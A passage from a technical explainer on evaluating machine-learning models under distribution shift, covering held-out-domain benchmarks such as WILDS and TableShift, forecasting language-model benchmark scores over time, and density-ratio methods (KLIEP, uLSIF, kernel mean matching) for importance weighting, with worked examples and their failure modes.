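In the first three rows the held-out forecast was better, but it was still too high by 6 to 17 points. Part of the excess arose because the researchers stopped training when the validation score peaked, which inflated that score slightly. The test domains for tumours and wheat were also unusually different. Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive, and the wheat validation set came mostly from Asia. Those two tests are closer to stress tests than to forecasts for a typical new site.

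In the last row, the familiar cameras gave the better forecast. About a third of the photos in the dataset contain no animal, and the validation cameras by chance had a smaller share of these, which lowered the model's accuracy on them. Even 32 randomly chosen domains can therefore be unrepresentative enough to distort the estimate. A developer can check for this by comparing the validation domains with what is known about the application, such as the expected share of empty photos.

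### Why a published gap may not carry over

Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets partly because performance dropped under the shift. They also required a realistic task and split, and training data varied enough that a model might learn to cope with the change. The gaps in WILDS therefore show how large a drop can be, but not how common such drops are. A developer can't estimate performance in use by subtracting a typical WILDS gap from a development score.

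The datasets the researchers left out show this. In BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, they tried to predict which kinds of object appear in each image and found no substantial drop in performance across changes in driver, weather, time or location. They found only modest drops for several other shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews, including changes over time. They also examined records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly by race and location, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results didn't reduce the differences, so the researchers could not attribute them to a shift.

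They excluded the genetics dataset ENCODE for other reasons. Performance generally did drop on new cell types, but no single model did well on all cell types, even when its training data included them.

Results also vary between training runs. On Camelyon17, ten runs that differed only in random seed had a mean accuracy of 70.3% at the test hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A developer who trains one model by the same method could easily get 64% or 77%. Koh and colleagues could not reliably identify the better runs using the training and validation data, so a developer should test the exact model that will go into use.

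The choice of validation data also affected the tumour model's results, though it made little difference on the other datasets. When the researchers tuned the model on familiar hospitals, it scored 98.7% at those hospitals and 65.8% at the test hospital. When they tuned it on a held-out hospital, it scored 93.2% at the familiar hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues note that tuning on familiar domains had worked better in earlier experiments on DomainBed, a benchmark with fewer and more dissimilar domains.

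Three training methods designed for robustness mostly failed to help. CORAL makes the model's internal features similar across domains, IRM encourages features that support the same predictor in every domain, and Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst domain. On Camelyon17 they scored 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for standard training. The exception was CivilComments, where Group DRO raised the worst-group score from 56.0% to 70.0%. A model trained with one of these methods therefore still needs a held-out test.

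### Newer models on the same data

The models behind the scores above date from around 2020, and later studies have tested pre-trained models on some of the same data. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) tested eight pre-trained image models on the five Camelyon17 hospitals. For each model, Koyun trained a simple classifier on each hospital's images and tested it on the other four, giving 20 pairs of hospitals. AUC varied with the pre-trained model and was lowest for CLIP, a general model of images and text, and PLIP, a similar model for pathology.

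Koyun also varied the number of labelled training images. Adding images from the training hospital generally improved the calibration of the classifier's probabilities at new hospitals. In four other transfers, between datasets that also defined a positive case differently, adding labelled images tended to make calibration worse. AUC and calibration aren't directly comparable with the accuracies in WILDS.

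The older kind of model still shows a large accuracy gap on Camelyon17. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) followed the original WILDS method, training a network from scratch on three hospitals. It reports 96.6% accuracy on familiar hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% on the two held-out ones.

According to *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), CLIP performs poorly on wildlife images (iWildCam) and satellite images (FMoW) with only its general pre-training, and fine-tuning on each dataset brings substantial gains. Scores on the same data thus depend on the starting model and any fine-tuning, so a published performance gap for one model is weak evidence about another.

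### Held-out domains in tables of records

Many models that banks, hospitals and governments use take a table row as input. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on such data. For each task, they tuned models made of decision trees and measured the drop in accuracy from familiar to held-out domains. Accuracy fell by 34.5 percentage points for predicting whether students in new schools would answer their next question correctly, 5.9 points for predicting hospital readmission among patients admitted from a new type of source, and 1.3 points for predicting income in a new region.

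TableShift, like WILDS, contains only tasks chosen for having a performance gap. Gardner and colleagues required each gap to be statistically significant, but the 2.6-point gap they list for voting has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

Across the 15 tasks and 19 types of model, accuracy in familiar domains correlated with accuracy in held-out ones (0.81). Familiar-domain accuracy and the change in the label distribution together explained 99% of the variation in held-out accuracy. That figure comes from a fit to existing results, and a developer won't know the change in labels beforehand. Still, it suggests that one of the first things to find out about a new site is how common the outcome is there.

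A small gap doesn't by itself make a model better. Some robust training methods in the study narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy in familiar domains. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% in familiar domains to 75% in the application is still more accurate there than one that stays at 72%.

In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFN v2, a newer model pre-trained on synthetic tables, on nine datasets from TableShift and a similar benchmark, WhyShift. TabPFN v2 had surpassed tree-based models on several ordinary benchmarks. Under shift, its average rank among seven models was 4.25, while the tree-based CatBoost and XGBoost averaged 2.00 and 2.25. It came closer to XGBoost under covariate shift than under concept shift. A developer who chose between these models on a random split might have picked one that did worse under shift.

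### Withholding the most recent period

When a developer holds out time periods, the training data should come first and the test data later, with the same delay between them as in the application. If the held-out years are chosen at random, a model could be trained on data from 2024 and tested on data from 2022, which never happens in use. If the training data end in December and the model will be in use from June for a year, the test period should start six months after the last training example and run for twelve months.

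Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, applied this idea to five datasets: school yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of research papers. They used two designs. One splits the data at a single date, such as 1970 for the portraits, and measures the average and worst scores over the later periods. The other updates the model period by period and tests each version on the next few periods, which is closer to how companies maintain their models. Under both designs, performance was on average 20% lower in later periods than in familiar ones, and none of the 13 training methods they tried closed the gap.

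Yao and colleagues also selected datasets on which performance dropped substantially and gradually, so their results are a poor guide to sudden changes, such as a hospital's switch to a new records system.

### Forecasting the scores of language models

A benchmark for language models often combines questions written over many years into one score. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, examined how well such a score predicts performance on later questions. They first trained separate small language models on web text from each year. They compared each model's loss on another year's text with the loss of the model trained on that year, to account for some years' text being harder to predict. The extra loss grew with the distance between the years and was larger when a model was tested on later text than on earlier text.

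For the main experiment, Thomas and colleagues ran 19 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families on 12 benchmarks with dated examples, covering subjects such as medicine, patents, law and computer security. They calculated each model's score for each year, then predicted the next year's score using only the earlier ones. They did the same by month where the dates allowed, and repeated the monthly analysis on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, using published results for 28 models on 1,055 problems. The table gives the average absolute error of some of their forecasts, in percentage points.

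| Forecast | Next year | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Most recent score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

For yearly forecasts, using the latest score as the prediction was nearly as good as using Chronos-2, a pre-trained forecasting model. Exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent scores more weight, helped more with monthly forecasts than with yearly ones, probably because one month's score is based on fewer examples and is noisier. On LiveCodeBench, the latest score was again about as good as any more complex method.

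OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did worse on more recent examples when predicting scientific citations, but better on more recent news questions. A developer therefore can't correct an old score by subtracting a fixed amount for each year.

Old results can also lead to the wrong choice of model. On the task of classifying research papers by title, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average over all earlier scores in each of 11 test years, but Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode was the best model in 10 of them. Across the benchmarks, yearly forecasts that took account of time roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

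These were forecasts after the fact. The models are recent and many of the examples are old, so in most cases the "future" questions date from before the model's training cut-off. An error of 2 points may be optimistic for text written after the model's release. Thomas and colleagues addressed this concern on LiveCodeBench by using only months after each model's cut-off, both for the forecasts and for the scores behind them. The latest score still had a 39% lower error than the plain average, so the advantage of recent data doesn't depend on questions the model may have seen in training.

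### Combining new places with later dates

Many models are used in new domains and at a later time, and testing each change separately can miss their joint effect. In the FMoW satellite images, Koh and colleagues found that accuracy differed between regions only when the test images also came from later years, so a test of the regions on images from the training years would have missed the problem. For a model that will be used at new hospitals next year, the closest available test is to train on earlier records from some hospitals and test on the latest records from others.

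## Estimating importance weights from unlabelled application data

Once a model is in use, even on trial, the developer has application inputs to compare with the development inputs. Under covariate shift, comparing the two is enough to estimate the importance weight of each development example, r(x) = q(x)/p(x). When the inputs fall into a few groups, such as day and night photos, the developer can divide each group's share of the application data by its share of the development data. This method doesn't work for individual photos, because no two have exactly the same pixels.

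The methods below take n development inputs and m application inputs, without labels, and return a weight for each development example.

### Why dividing two densities works badly

The obvious way to estimate the weights is to estimate p from the development inputs and q from the application inputs, then divide q by p. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) warn in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* that the division magnifies errors. Suppose an input has a density of 0.05 in the application and 0.01 in development, so its true weight is 5. If the estimate of q is off by 0.005, the estimated weight is 4.5 or 5.5. The same error in p gives a weight of 3.3 or 10. Errors are magnified most where development examples are rare, and those examples often need the largest weights.

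Estimating both densities is also a harder task than the developer needs to solve. The developer needs only their ratio, and many pairs of densities have the same ratio. *Direct Learning of Sparse Changes in Markov Networks by Density Ratio Estimation* (Liu, Quinn and colleagues, 2013) cites the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that someone with limited information should solve the problem at hand directly, because the information may be too little to solve a more general one.

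Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, prove that the density ratio can sometimes be estimated well when the densities themselves cannot. If development and application have the same density, the ratio is 1 everywhere. Adding a narrow spike of fixed height to both densities at the same point, and removing the same amount of probability from both nearby, leaves the ratio at 1. For any sample size, a narrow enough spike will almost certainly go unnoticed, so no method can guarantee a good estimate of the density at that point. Their estimator of the ratio still works for every problem in the same class, because it requires only that the ratio be smooth.

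Division is sometimes a reasonable choice. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each data point and adds up the bumps. Holzmann and Meister show that dividing two such estimates with bumps of the same width is the simplest case of their direct estimator.

### A classifier that separates the two datasets

A developer can get the ratio from an ordinary classifier, separate from the model under test:

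1. Label every development input 0 and every application input 1.
2. Train a classifier to estimate D(x), the probability that input x came from the application.
3. Convert the probability to odds, D(x)/(1 − D(x)).
4. Multiply the odds by n/m.

In the combined data, application and development inputs occur at x in the proportion m q(x) to n p(x). An ideal classifier's odds that an input x came from the application data are therefore m q(x)/(n p(x)), and multiplying by n/m gives the density ratio q(x)/p(x).

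In the earlier photo example, the development set had 900 day photos and 100 night photos. Suppose the developer also has 500 application photos, half of them taken at night. Of the 350 night photos in the combined data, 250 come from the application and 100 from development, so the odds are 250/100, or 2.5. Multiplying by 1,000/500 gives a weight of 5. For day photos the odds are 250/900, or 0.278, and the weight is 0.556.

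*Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) derives the same formula from Bayes' rule and then uses the plain odds, which is correct when the two samples are the same size. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes the sample sizes equal on average by choosing the dataset for each training item with a fair coin toss.

With logistic regression, the logarithm of the ratio is a weighted sum of the input's features. Neural networks and decision trees allow more complicated ratios. The developer should tune the classifier's settings by the quality of its probabilities on held-out inputs rather than by its accuracy. A classifier that gives 0.95 when the right probability is 0.90 makes the same yes-or-no decision, but its odds are 19 instead of 9, so the weight more than doubles.

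### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the development inputs resemble the application inputs on average, across a very large set of features. The features come from a kernel K(x, x′), a measure of similarity that is typically near 1 for almost identical inputs and near 0 for very different ones. The method minimises the squared distance between two averages:

‖ (1/n) Σ wᵢ K(·, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ K(·, x′ⱼ) ‖²

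Here the xᵢ are development inputs with weights wᵢ, and the x′ⱼ are application inputs. Each average is a function that gives the typical similarity of any input to one of the datasets. Usually, every weight must lie between 0 and a limit B, and the average weight must be within a small tolerance of one. The objective is quadratic in the weights, so standard software can find the minimum.

For the photos, let the similarity be 1 for two photos taken at the same time of day and 0 otherwise. The objective is then:

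(0.9 w_day − 0.5)² + (0.1 w_night − 0.5)²

It reaches zero at the correct weights, 0.556 for day photos and 5 for night photos. If the developer sets B to 3 and requires an average weight of exactly one, the night weight is limited to 3 and the day weight rises to 0.778. Night photos then make up 30% of the weighted data instead of 50%, and the estimated accuracy is 87.5% instead of 82.5%.

The developer has to choose B and the tolerance, as well as the kernel width, which determines how close two inputs must be to count as similar. These choices are hard to check because the standard version returns weights only for the development examples used in the fit, rather than a ratio function that the developer could test on held-out inputs.

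### KLIEP

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) fits a function r(x). Multiplying the development density by the right ratio gives the application density, so r(x)p(x) should match q(x). KLIEP measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Liu and colleagues expand as follows:

average over Q of log [q(x) / (r(x)p(x))] = constant − average over Q of log r(x)

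The constant does not depend on r, so the developer can ignore it and solve this problem:

maximise (1/m) Σ log r(x′ⱼ), subject to (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ) = 1 and r(x) ≥ 0

Without the first constraint, scaling up r would increase the objective without limit. For the photos, giving every example a weight of 1 makes the average log ratio 0. The maximum is 0.511, reached with weights of 0.556 and 5.

The usual model for r is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on application inputs. Fitting it is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one, but the search can be slow. A log-linear model instead takes the exponential of a weighted sum of features and divides it by its average over the development data, which automatically satisfies both constraints. For the bump model, the developer can hold out some application inputs and choose the bump width that gives them the highest average log ratio.

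### LSIF and uLSIF

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) minimises the squared error of the ratio itself. The developer doesn't know the true ratio, but expanding the square removes the need for it:

½ × average over P of (r(x) − q(x)/p(x))²

= ½ × average over P of r(x)² − average over P of r(x) × q(x)/p(x) + constant

= ½ × average over P of r(x)² − average over Q of r(x) + constant

The last step works because weighting the development distribution by q(x)/p(x) gives the application distribution. Both remaining averages are easy to estimate, one from each dataset.

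Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, describe the usual model, a sum of basis functions φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, with coefficients α. Let H be the matrix of development averages of φₖ(x)φₗ(x), and let h be the list of application averages of φₖ(x). The objective becomes:

½ αᵀHα − hᵀα

LSIF adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients and requires every coefficient to be at least zero. Unconstrained LSIF, or uLSIF, drops that requirement and uses a squared penalty, (λ/2)αᵀα. Setting the derivative to zero gives Hα − h + λα = 0, so the solution is:

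α = (H + λI)⁻¹h

where I is the identity matrix. If the fitted ratio is negative anywhere, uLSIF replaces it with zero. The developer has to choose the basis functions (usually the width and number of bell-shaped bumps) and the penalty λ.

The photo example needs only two basis functions. One equals 1 for day photos and 0 for night photos, and the other does the reverse. H then has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and both entries of h are 0.5. The weights are 0.5/(0.9 + λ) for day photos and 0.5/(0.1 + λ) for night photos. The table shows the weighted accuracy for four values of the penalty λ, calculated by dividing the total weight of the correct predictions by the total weight of all predictions.

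| Penalty λ | Day weight | Night weight | Night share of weighted data | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 5 | 50% | 82.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.549 | 4.55 | 47.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 35.7% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.455 | 16.1% | 91.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 halves the night weight but lowers the day weight by only a tenth, because it is as large as the night entry in H but much smaller than the day entry. The penalty therefore most reduces the weights of inputs that are rare in development, which here need the most extra weight. As the penalty grows, the estimate moves back towards the unweighted development score of 92.5%.

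There is no reason to use a penalty with only two groups and plenty of photos. But when there are hundreds of overlapping bumps, several combinations of coefficients fit the data almost equally well, and without a penalty the weights would mostly reflect chance differences between the samples.

### What the methods have in common

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) groups kernel mean matching, KLIEP and uLSIF as methods that minimise a divergence between the weighted development data and the application data. A more specific connection comes from Bregman divergences. For a convex function f, the Bregman divergence between the true ratio r* and an estimate r is the height of f at r* above the tangent line to f at r:

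f(r*) − f(r) − f′(r)(r* − r)

Average this over the development distribution and use the fact that r*(x)p(x) = q(x). Apart from a constant, what remains is:

average over P of [r f′(r) − f(r)] − average over Q of f′(r)

Different choices of f give different methods.

| f(t) | Quantity to minimise | Method |
|---|---|---|
| t²/2 | ½ average over P of r² − average over Q of r | LSIF, uLSIF |
| t log t − t | average over P of r − average over Q of log r | KLIEP |
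| t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | average over P of log(1 + r) + average over Q of log(1 + 1/r) | Logistic classifier, equal samples |

KLIEP constrains the average weight over P to be one, which leaves only the log term in its objective. Minimising the unpenalised LSIF objective, the squared-error fit, makes the weighted development average of every basis function equal its application average. Kernel mean matching aims for the same equality with the features of its kernel.

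If the model for the ratio is flexible enough and the data unlimited, all these methods give the same weights. Otherwise, their weights can differ because they penalise errors differently. For development inputs that are equally common, the squared-error fit penalises a small error in a weight of 5 as heavily as an equal error in a weight of 0.5. KLIEP penalises the error at 0.5 ten times as heavily as the one at 5, and the logistic classifier 40 times as heavily. The squared-error fit thus places more emphasis on getting the large weights right, but a few extreme inputs can also influence it more.

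### Fitting and checking the weights

The developer should fit the weights on one part of the data and calculate the weighted score on another. A flexible ratio model can overfit to chance features of the examples it was fitted on, including features that happen to correlate with the model's mistakes. Kato and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting, which still uses all the data. They split both datasets in half, fit the ratio on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and combine the results. Because fitting the weights needs no labels, a developer can also use the model's training inputs, provided they come from the same distribution as the labelled test set.

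Held-out inputs can also guide the choice of penalty and kernel width. For LSIF, the developer calculates half the average squared weight on held-out development inputs, subtracts the average weight on held-out application inputs, and chooses the settings with the lowest score. With unlimited photos, the score would be −1.39 for a penalty of 0, −1.08 for a penalty of 0.1 and −0.5 for equal weights, so the developer would choose no penalty. The score measures how well the weights fit the inputs, but it can't show whether covariate shift holds.

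Weights should also average one over the development data, but with a penalty of 0.1 they average only 0.7. Dividing the weighted number of correct photos by 1,000 would then give an accuracy of 60.3%, and dividing the weighted number of errors by 1,000 would give an error rate of 9.8%. These don't add up to 100%. Dividing by the total weight instead fixes this, giving 86.1% and 13.9%. But it multiplies every weight by the same number, so it does not restore the missing weight on night photos.

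The analyst must also choose which features to use. Raw inputs such as pixels have many dimensions, which makes the ratio hard to estimate and can concentrate the weight on a few examples. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* fits one ratio on the raw inputs and then another on features that a network has learned. Wang and Rudin reduced the inputs to fewer than four dimensions, often to one. They proved that, when the ratios are exact, such a reduction raises the expected effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones.

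The reduction can also introduce bias. Wang and Rudin show that the bias is small if the discarded features have similar distributions in both datasets given the kept features, or if the kept features nearly determine the loss. In a simulation with 12 features, only two of which affected the outcome, they used the weights to train new models. With 100 examples, the average loss in the application was 0.13 after reduction to one dimension and 0.26 with either ordinary weighting or no weighting. In a second simulation, designed to show how the reduction can fail, the bias was severe. On real data, the reduction helped only sometimes.

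For a neural network, the last layer's features are a natural choice for estimating the weights, since the network's predictions depend only on them. But the correct label may also depend on something those features leave out. For example, if the features don't reflect a scanner's age, and older scanners produce more misleading images, weights based on those features won't account for the effect of a change in scanners.

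### How much data the ratio requires

Recent theory shows how quickly a ratio estimate can improve with more data. Holzmann and Meister prove that the mean squared error of their estimate at a given input shrinks in proportion to:

min(n, m)^(−2β/(2β + d))

where d is the number of input dimensions and β measures how smooth the ratio is. They also show that no estimator can achieve a faster rate across all ratios that are equally smooth. The smaller dataset sets the limit, so a million development inputs can't make up for having only 200 from the application. For β = 2, which roughly means that the ratio has no abrupt bends, halving the typical error takes about 5.7 times as much data in one dimension and 128 times as much in ten.

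Images and text have far more than ten dimensions, but they vary in a limited number of ways. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) cites recent proofs that neural networks can exploit this, making the error depend on the data's effective dimension rather than the number of pixels. The rates also describe the error at single inputs, and averages can be easier to estimate. Holzmann and Meister show this for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average of the log ratio. If β exceeds d/2 and the ratio stays between known positive limits, the mean squared error of their estimate falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

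Many earlier results assume that the ratio has an upper limit, which is often false. If development inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the application density is −log(x), the ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, deal with this by comparing the application with a mixture of the two datasets. If a share α of the mixture comes from the application, this relative ratio is:

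r(x) / (α r(x) + 1 − α)

The relative ratio can't exceed 1/α. The method estimates it with a form of kernel mean matching that returns a function, caps the estimate, and converts it back to an ordinary ratio. The night photos have a true weight of 5, so with α at one half their relative ratio is 1.67. An estimate 5% too high, 1.75, converts back to a weight of 7. The cap limits how large such errors can become.

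They prove that their estimate of the relative ratio improves at the best possible rate, given assumptions about its smoothness. For label shift, Liu and Guo use a version of kernel mean matching whose weights depend on a numerical label.

### Constrained density-ratio networks

A neural network can represent complicated ratios, but the plain LSIF objective doesn't force the importance weights to average exactly one. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) adds this as a constraint. It also requires the weighted development averages of a few chosen features, such as age and working hours, to match the application averages. During training, the penalty for violating a constraint rises as long as the violation persists.

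They first tested the network on simulated data for which they knew the true ratio, with 10,000 development inputs centred on 0 and 10,000 application inputs centred on 0.5. The root mean square error of the weights was 0.127 without constraints, 0.094 with the constraint on the average weight, and 0.080 when the network also had to match the averages of x and x², all above their target of 0.05. Even the unconstrained network passed every check on these averages, so passing such checks doesn't show that the individual weights are right. The unconstrained network's error was about 0.065 early in training and then rose, which suggests that a developer should use held-out inputs to decide when to stop training.

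With the application inputs further away, at 1.5 and 2, the average squared weight came out 26% to 87% too low. The network had underestimated the largest weights, the same kind of error that the uLSIF penalty caused for night photos.

Enabe and Provasi also estimated the application loss of simple linear models in 100 simulated runs. All the estimates fell within three or four standard errors of the true value, depending on the size of the shift. This test was easier than it looks because the loss depended only on the average of x², which the constraints had already forced to match. Accuracy on real inputs would rarely depend on so few averages.

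The second part of their method is a guarantee from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits the true average loss of a model chosen at random from a distribution over models. Let π be a distribution fixed before seeing the n labelled examples, and ρ the distribution chosen afterwards. If the weighted loss always lies between 0 and 1 and the weights come from separate data, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

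true weighted loss ≤ measured weighted loss + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1)]

KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, so the margin is wider the more the data influenced the choice of model. A developer testing one finished model can set the divergence to zero. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is then 2.7 points. Weights above 1 break the assumption about the range of the loss, so Enabe and Provasi cap the weights at 5 and divide them by 5. This makes the margin five times as wide on the original scale, or 13.3 points. They also prove an "anytime" version that holds simultaneously for all sample sizes above a minimum, so a developer can check the result repeatedly as data arrive.

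The bound limits the error from having a finite labelled sample. It is valid for the application data only if the weights are accurate and covariate shift holds. Enabe and Provasi tested a tighter form of it on six real shifts: one between two periods of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, and five between pairs of US states in income prediction. They trained ten models for each shift and counted how often the bound was at least as high as the actual application error.

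| Shift | Change in share of positive labels, percentage points | Models for which the bound held |
|---|---|---|
| New York to Vermont, Texas to Wyoming, California to New York | Little or none | 100% |
| Florida to Alaska | 6 | 40% |
| California to South Dakota | 14 | 30% |
| Bank marketing, earlier to later months | 42 | 0% |

The median was 70%, below the 90% target the researchers had set in advance. They attribute the failures to label shift, which is plausible, particularly for the bank, where the share of customers who signed up rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. That rise doesn't prove label shift, though, because covariate shift can also change the share of labels. Errors in the estimated ratio and the cap on the weights may also have contributed to the failures. A developer without application labels could not have known which of the six bounds to trust.

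### Cost and measured results

The methods differ considerably in the computing they require.

| Method | Main computation |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Ordinary training, in small batches if the dataset is large |
| Kernel mean matching | Quadratic optimisation with one unknown per development example |
| KLIEP | Repeated steps of convex optimisation |
| LSIF | Quadratic optimisation with one unknown per basis function |
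| uLSIF | One set of linear equations, with one unknown per basis function |

Kernel mean matching uses a table of similarities between every pair of development examples, so 50,000 examples require 2.5 billion entries. uLSIF with 200 basis functions instead solves a system of 200 linear equations, regardless of the number of examples.

A method's speed does not indicate its accuracy. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (Loog, 2021) compared methods on 14 small public datasets, in an experiment first presented in 2012. Loog created a shift by removing about four-fifths of the examples from certain regions of the development data, then used each method's weights to train simple classifiers. KLIEP did slightly better than dividing two density estimates, and uLSIF generally did worst. KLIEP failed to return usable weights on four of the datasets, and uLSIF failed on up to four, depending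 on the size of the training set. Direct estimation therefore had little advantage in this experiment, perhaps because 12 of the datasets had 12 or fewer dimensions after processing.

Loog's own method did best overall and has nothing to tune. It weights each development example by one plus the number of application inputs that are closer to it than to any other development example. A developer could use it as a quick check on a more complicated method. The published results don't include unweighted training, so they don't show how much any of these methods helped.

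On the bank and income data, Enabe and Provasi also used the weights to train new models. Compared with unweighted training, weights from their network reduced the application error by 1.4% to 5.9% in relative terms for four of the five state pairs, and increased it for the fifth, Florida to Alaska. They did better than the classifier method's weights on five of the six shifts. The comparison with KLIEP and uLSIF is not very informative, because the researchers ran both with default settings and got nearly equal weights for all examples. With these weights, the effective sample size was about 97% of the actual one, compared with 9% to 28% for the classifier method. A figure near 100% can mean that the datasets are alike or that the ratio model has failed to find the difference, so a developer should check which is true.

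These experiments measured how much the weights help in training a new model, which may not match how well they predict an existing model's accuracy. The earlier comparison of KLIEP with SEES and BBSE is more direct evidence about predicting accuracy, although the real shifts in it may not have been pure covariate shifts.

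## When importance weights fail, and how to repair them

Even correct importance weights can give a poor estimate of application performance. This happens when some application inputs have no counterpart in the development data (missing overlap) or when their counterparts are rare (weak overlap).

Suppose 20% of the application photos show snow, 40% are ordinary day photos and 40% are ordinary night photos. The development set still has 900 day photos, 100 night photos and no snow. The correct weights are 0.4/0.9 = 0.444 for day photos and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for night photos. They average 0.8 instead of 1 because no development example represents the snow photos. Dividing by the total weight gives an accuracy of 82.5% for the ordinary photos only. Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66%, if the model is wrong on every snow photo, to 86%, if it is right on all of them. Chen and colleagues call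 this "support shift".

With weak overlap, the weighted estimate is right on average, but it can be far off in any one sample because a few examples determine most of it.

### Effective sample size

The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If half the application photos are night photos, the weights are 0.556 for day photos and 5 for night photos. Over all 1,000 photos, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. If nine tenths are night photos, the weights are 0.111 and 9, their squares add up to 8,111, and the effective sample size falls to 123. The estimated accuracy is then 72.5%, with a standard error of about 4 points. Almost all of that error comes from the 100 night photos, so labelling 300 more of them would halve it, while labelling thousands more day photos would barely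 reduce it.

The formula for effective sample size, n/(1 + variance of the weights), is an approximation. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) derives it from the exact definition, which is n times the variance of an estimate from n labelled application examples, divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. The derivation takes two rounds of approximation, and the resulting formula no longer includes the loss. When half the photos are night photos, the formula gives an effective sample size of 360, which implies a standard error of 2.0 points. The actual standard error is 2.3 points, which corresponds to 268 examples, because the model's results vary most on the night photos, which have the large weights.

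The formula also can't return less than 1, even when the weighted estimate has infinite variance. Elvira and colleagues consider this a major defect.

### Why more features make it worse

Suppose each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in development and 0.5 in the application. For one feature, the weight is exp(0.5x − 0.125), and the average squared weight is exp(0.25), or 1.28. If the features are independent, their weights multiply, so with 20 features the average squared weight is exp(5), about 148. Because the weights average 1, the effective sample size is the number of examples divided by the average squared weight.

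| Features | Average squared weight | Effective size of 1,000 examples | Best accuracy at telling the datasets apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 779 | 60% |
| 5 | 3.49 | 287 | 71% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 82 | 79% |
| 20 | 148 | 7 | 87% |

Although no single feature has shifted much, 1,000 development examples have an effective sample size of about 7. A developer who calculated the effective sample size from an actual sample would usually get a higher, misleading figure, because half of the average squared weight of 148 comes from inputs that make up about four in a million development examples. A sample of 1,000 will almost never contain such an input.

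*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how restrictive the overlap requirement is when there are many features. The paper compares treated and untreated people in causal inference, but the same mathematics applies here. If every weight lies between 1/9 and 9, and the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the paper's bound implies that the two datasets' means can differ by at most 0.27 on average across 100 features, and by at most 0.027 across 10,000. The means can differ more if the features are highly correlated, so that most of their variation lies in a few directions.

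### Weights with infinite variance

A wider spread in the application can harm importance weighting more than a change in the mean. If a feature is normally distributed in both datasets and its variance in the application is at least twice its variance in development, the weights have infinite variance. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives an example with equal means and standard deviations of 1 in development and 10 in the application. Most application inputs then lie far from the centre, where there are almost no development examples. In a sample of n development examples, the weight of the most extreme one grows roughly as n^0.99, so a few examples outweigh all the rest however large the sample.

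Cortes and colleagues also proved a bound that connects the error to the average squared weight. If no weight exceeds M and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true loss ≤ weighted loss + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √[2 × average squared weight × ln(1/δ)/n]

The square-root term depends on the effective sample size, which is n divided by the average squared weight. For the photos with nine tenths at night and δ = 0.05, the margin is 24 points, much wider than the standard error suggests, because the bound must hold for any pattern of losses. They proved a similar guarantee for weights with no upper limit, provided the average squared weight is finite. Its margin shrinks more slowly, as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2).

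In a two-dimensional simulation, classifiers were trained using the weights. Training succeeded when the standard deviation of the development data was 0.75 times that of the application data, a ratio that keeps the variance of the weights finite. When the ratio was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples.

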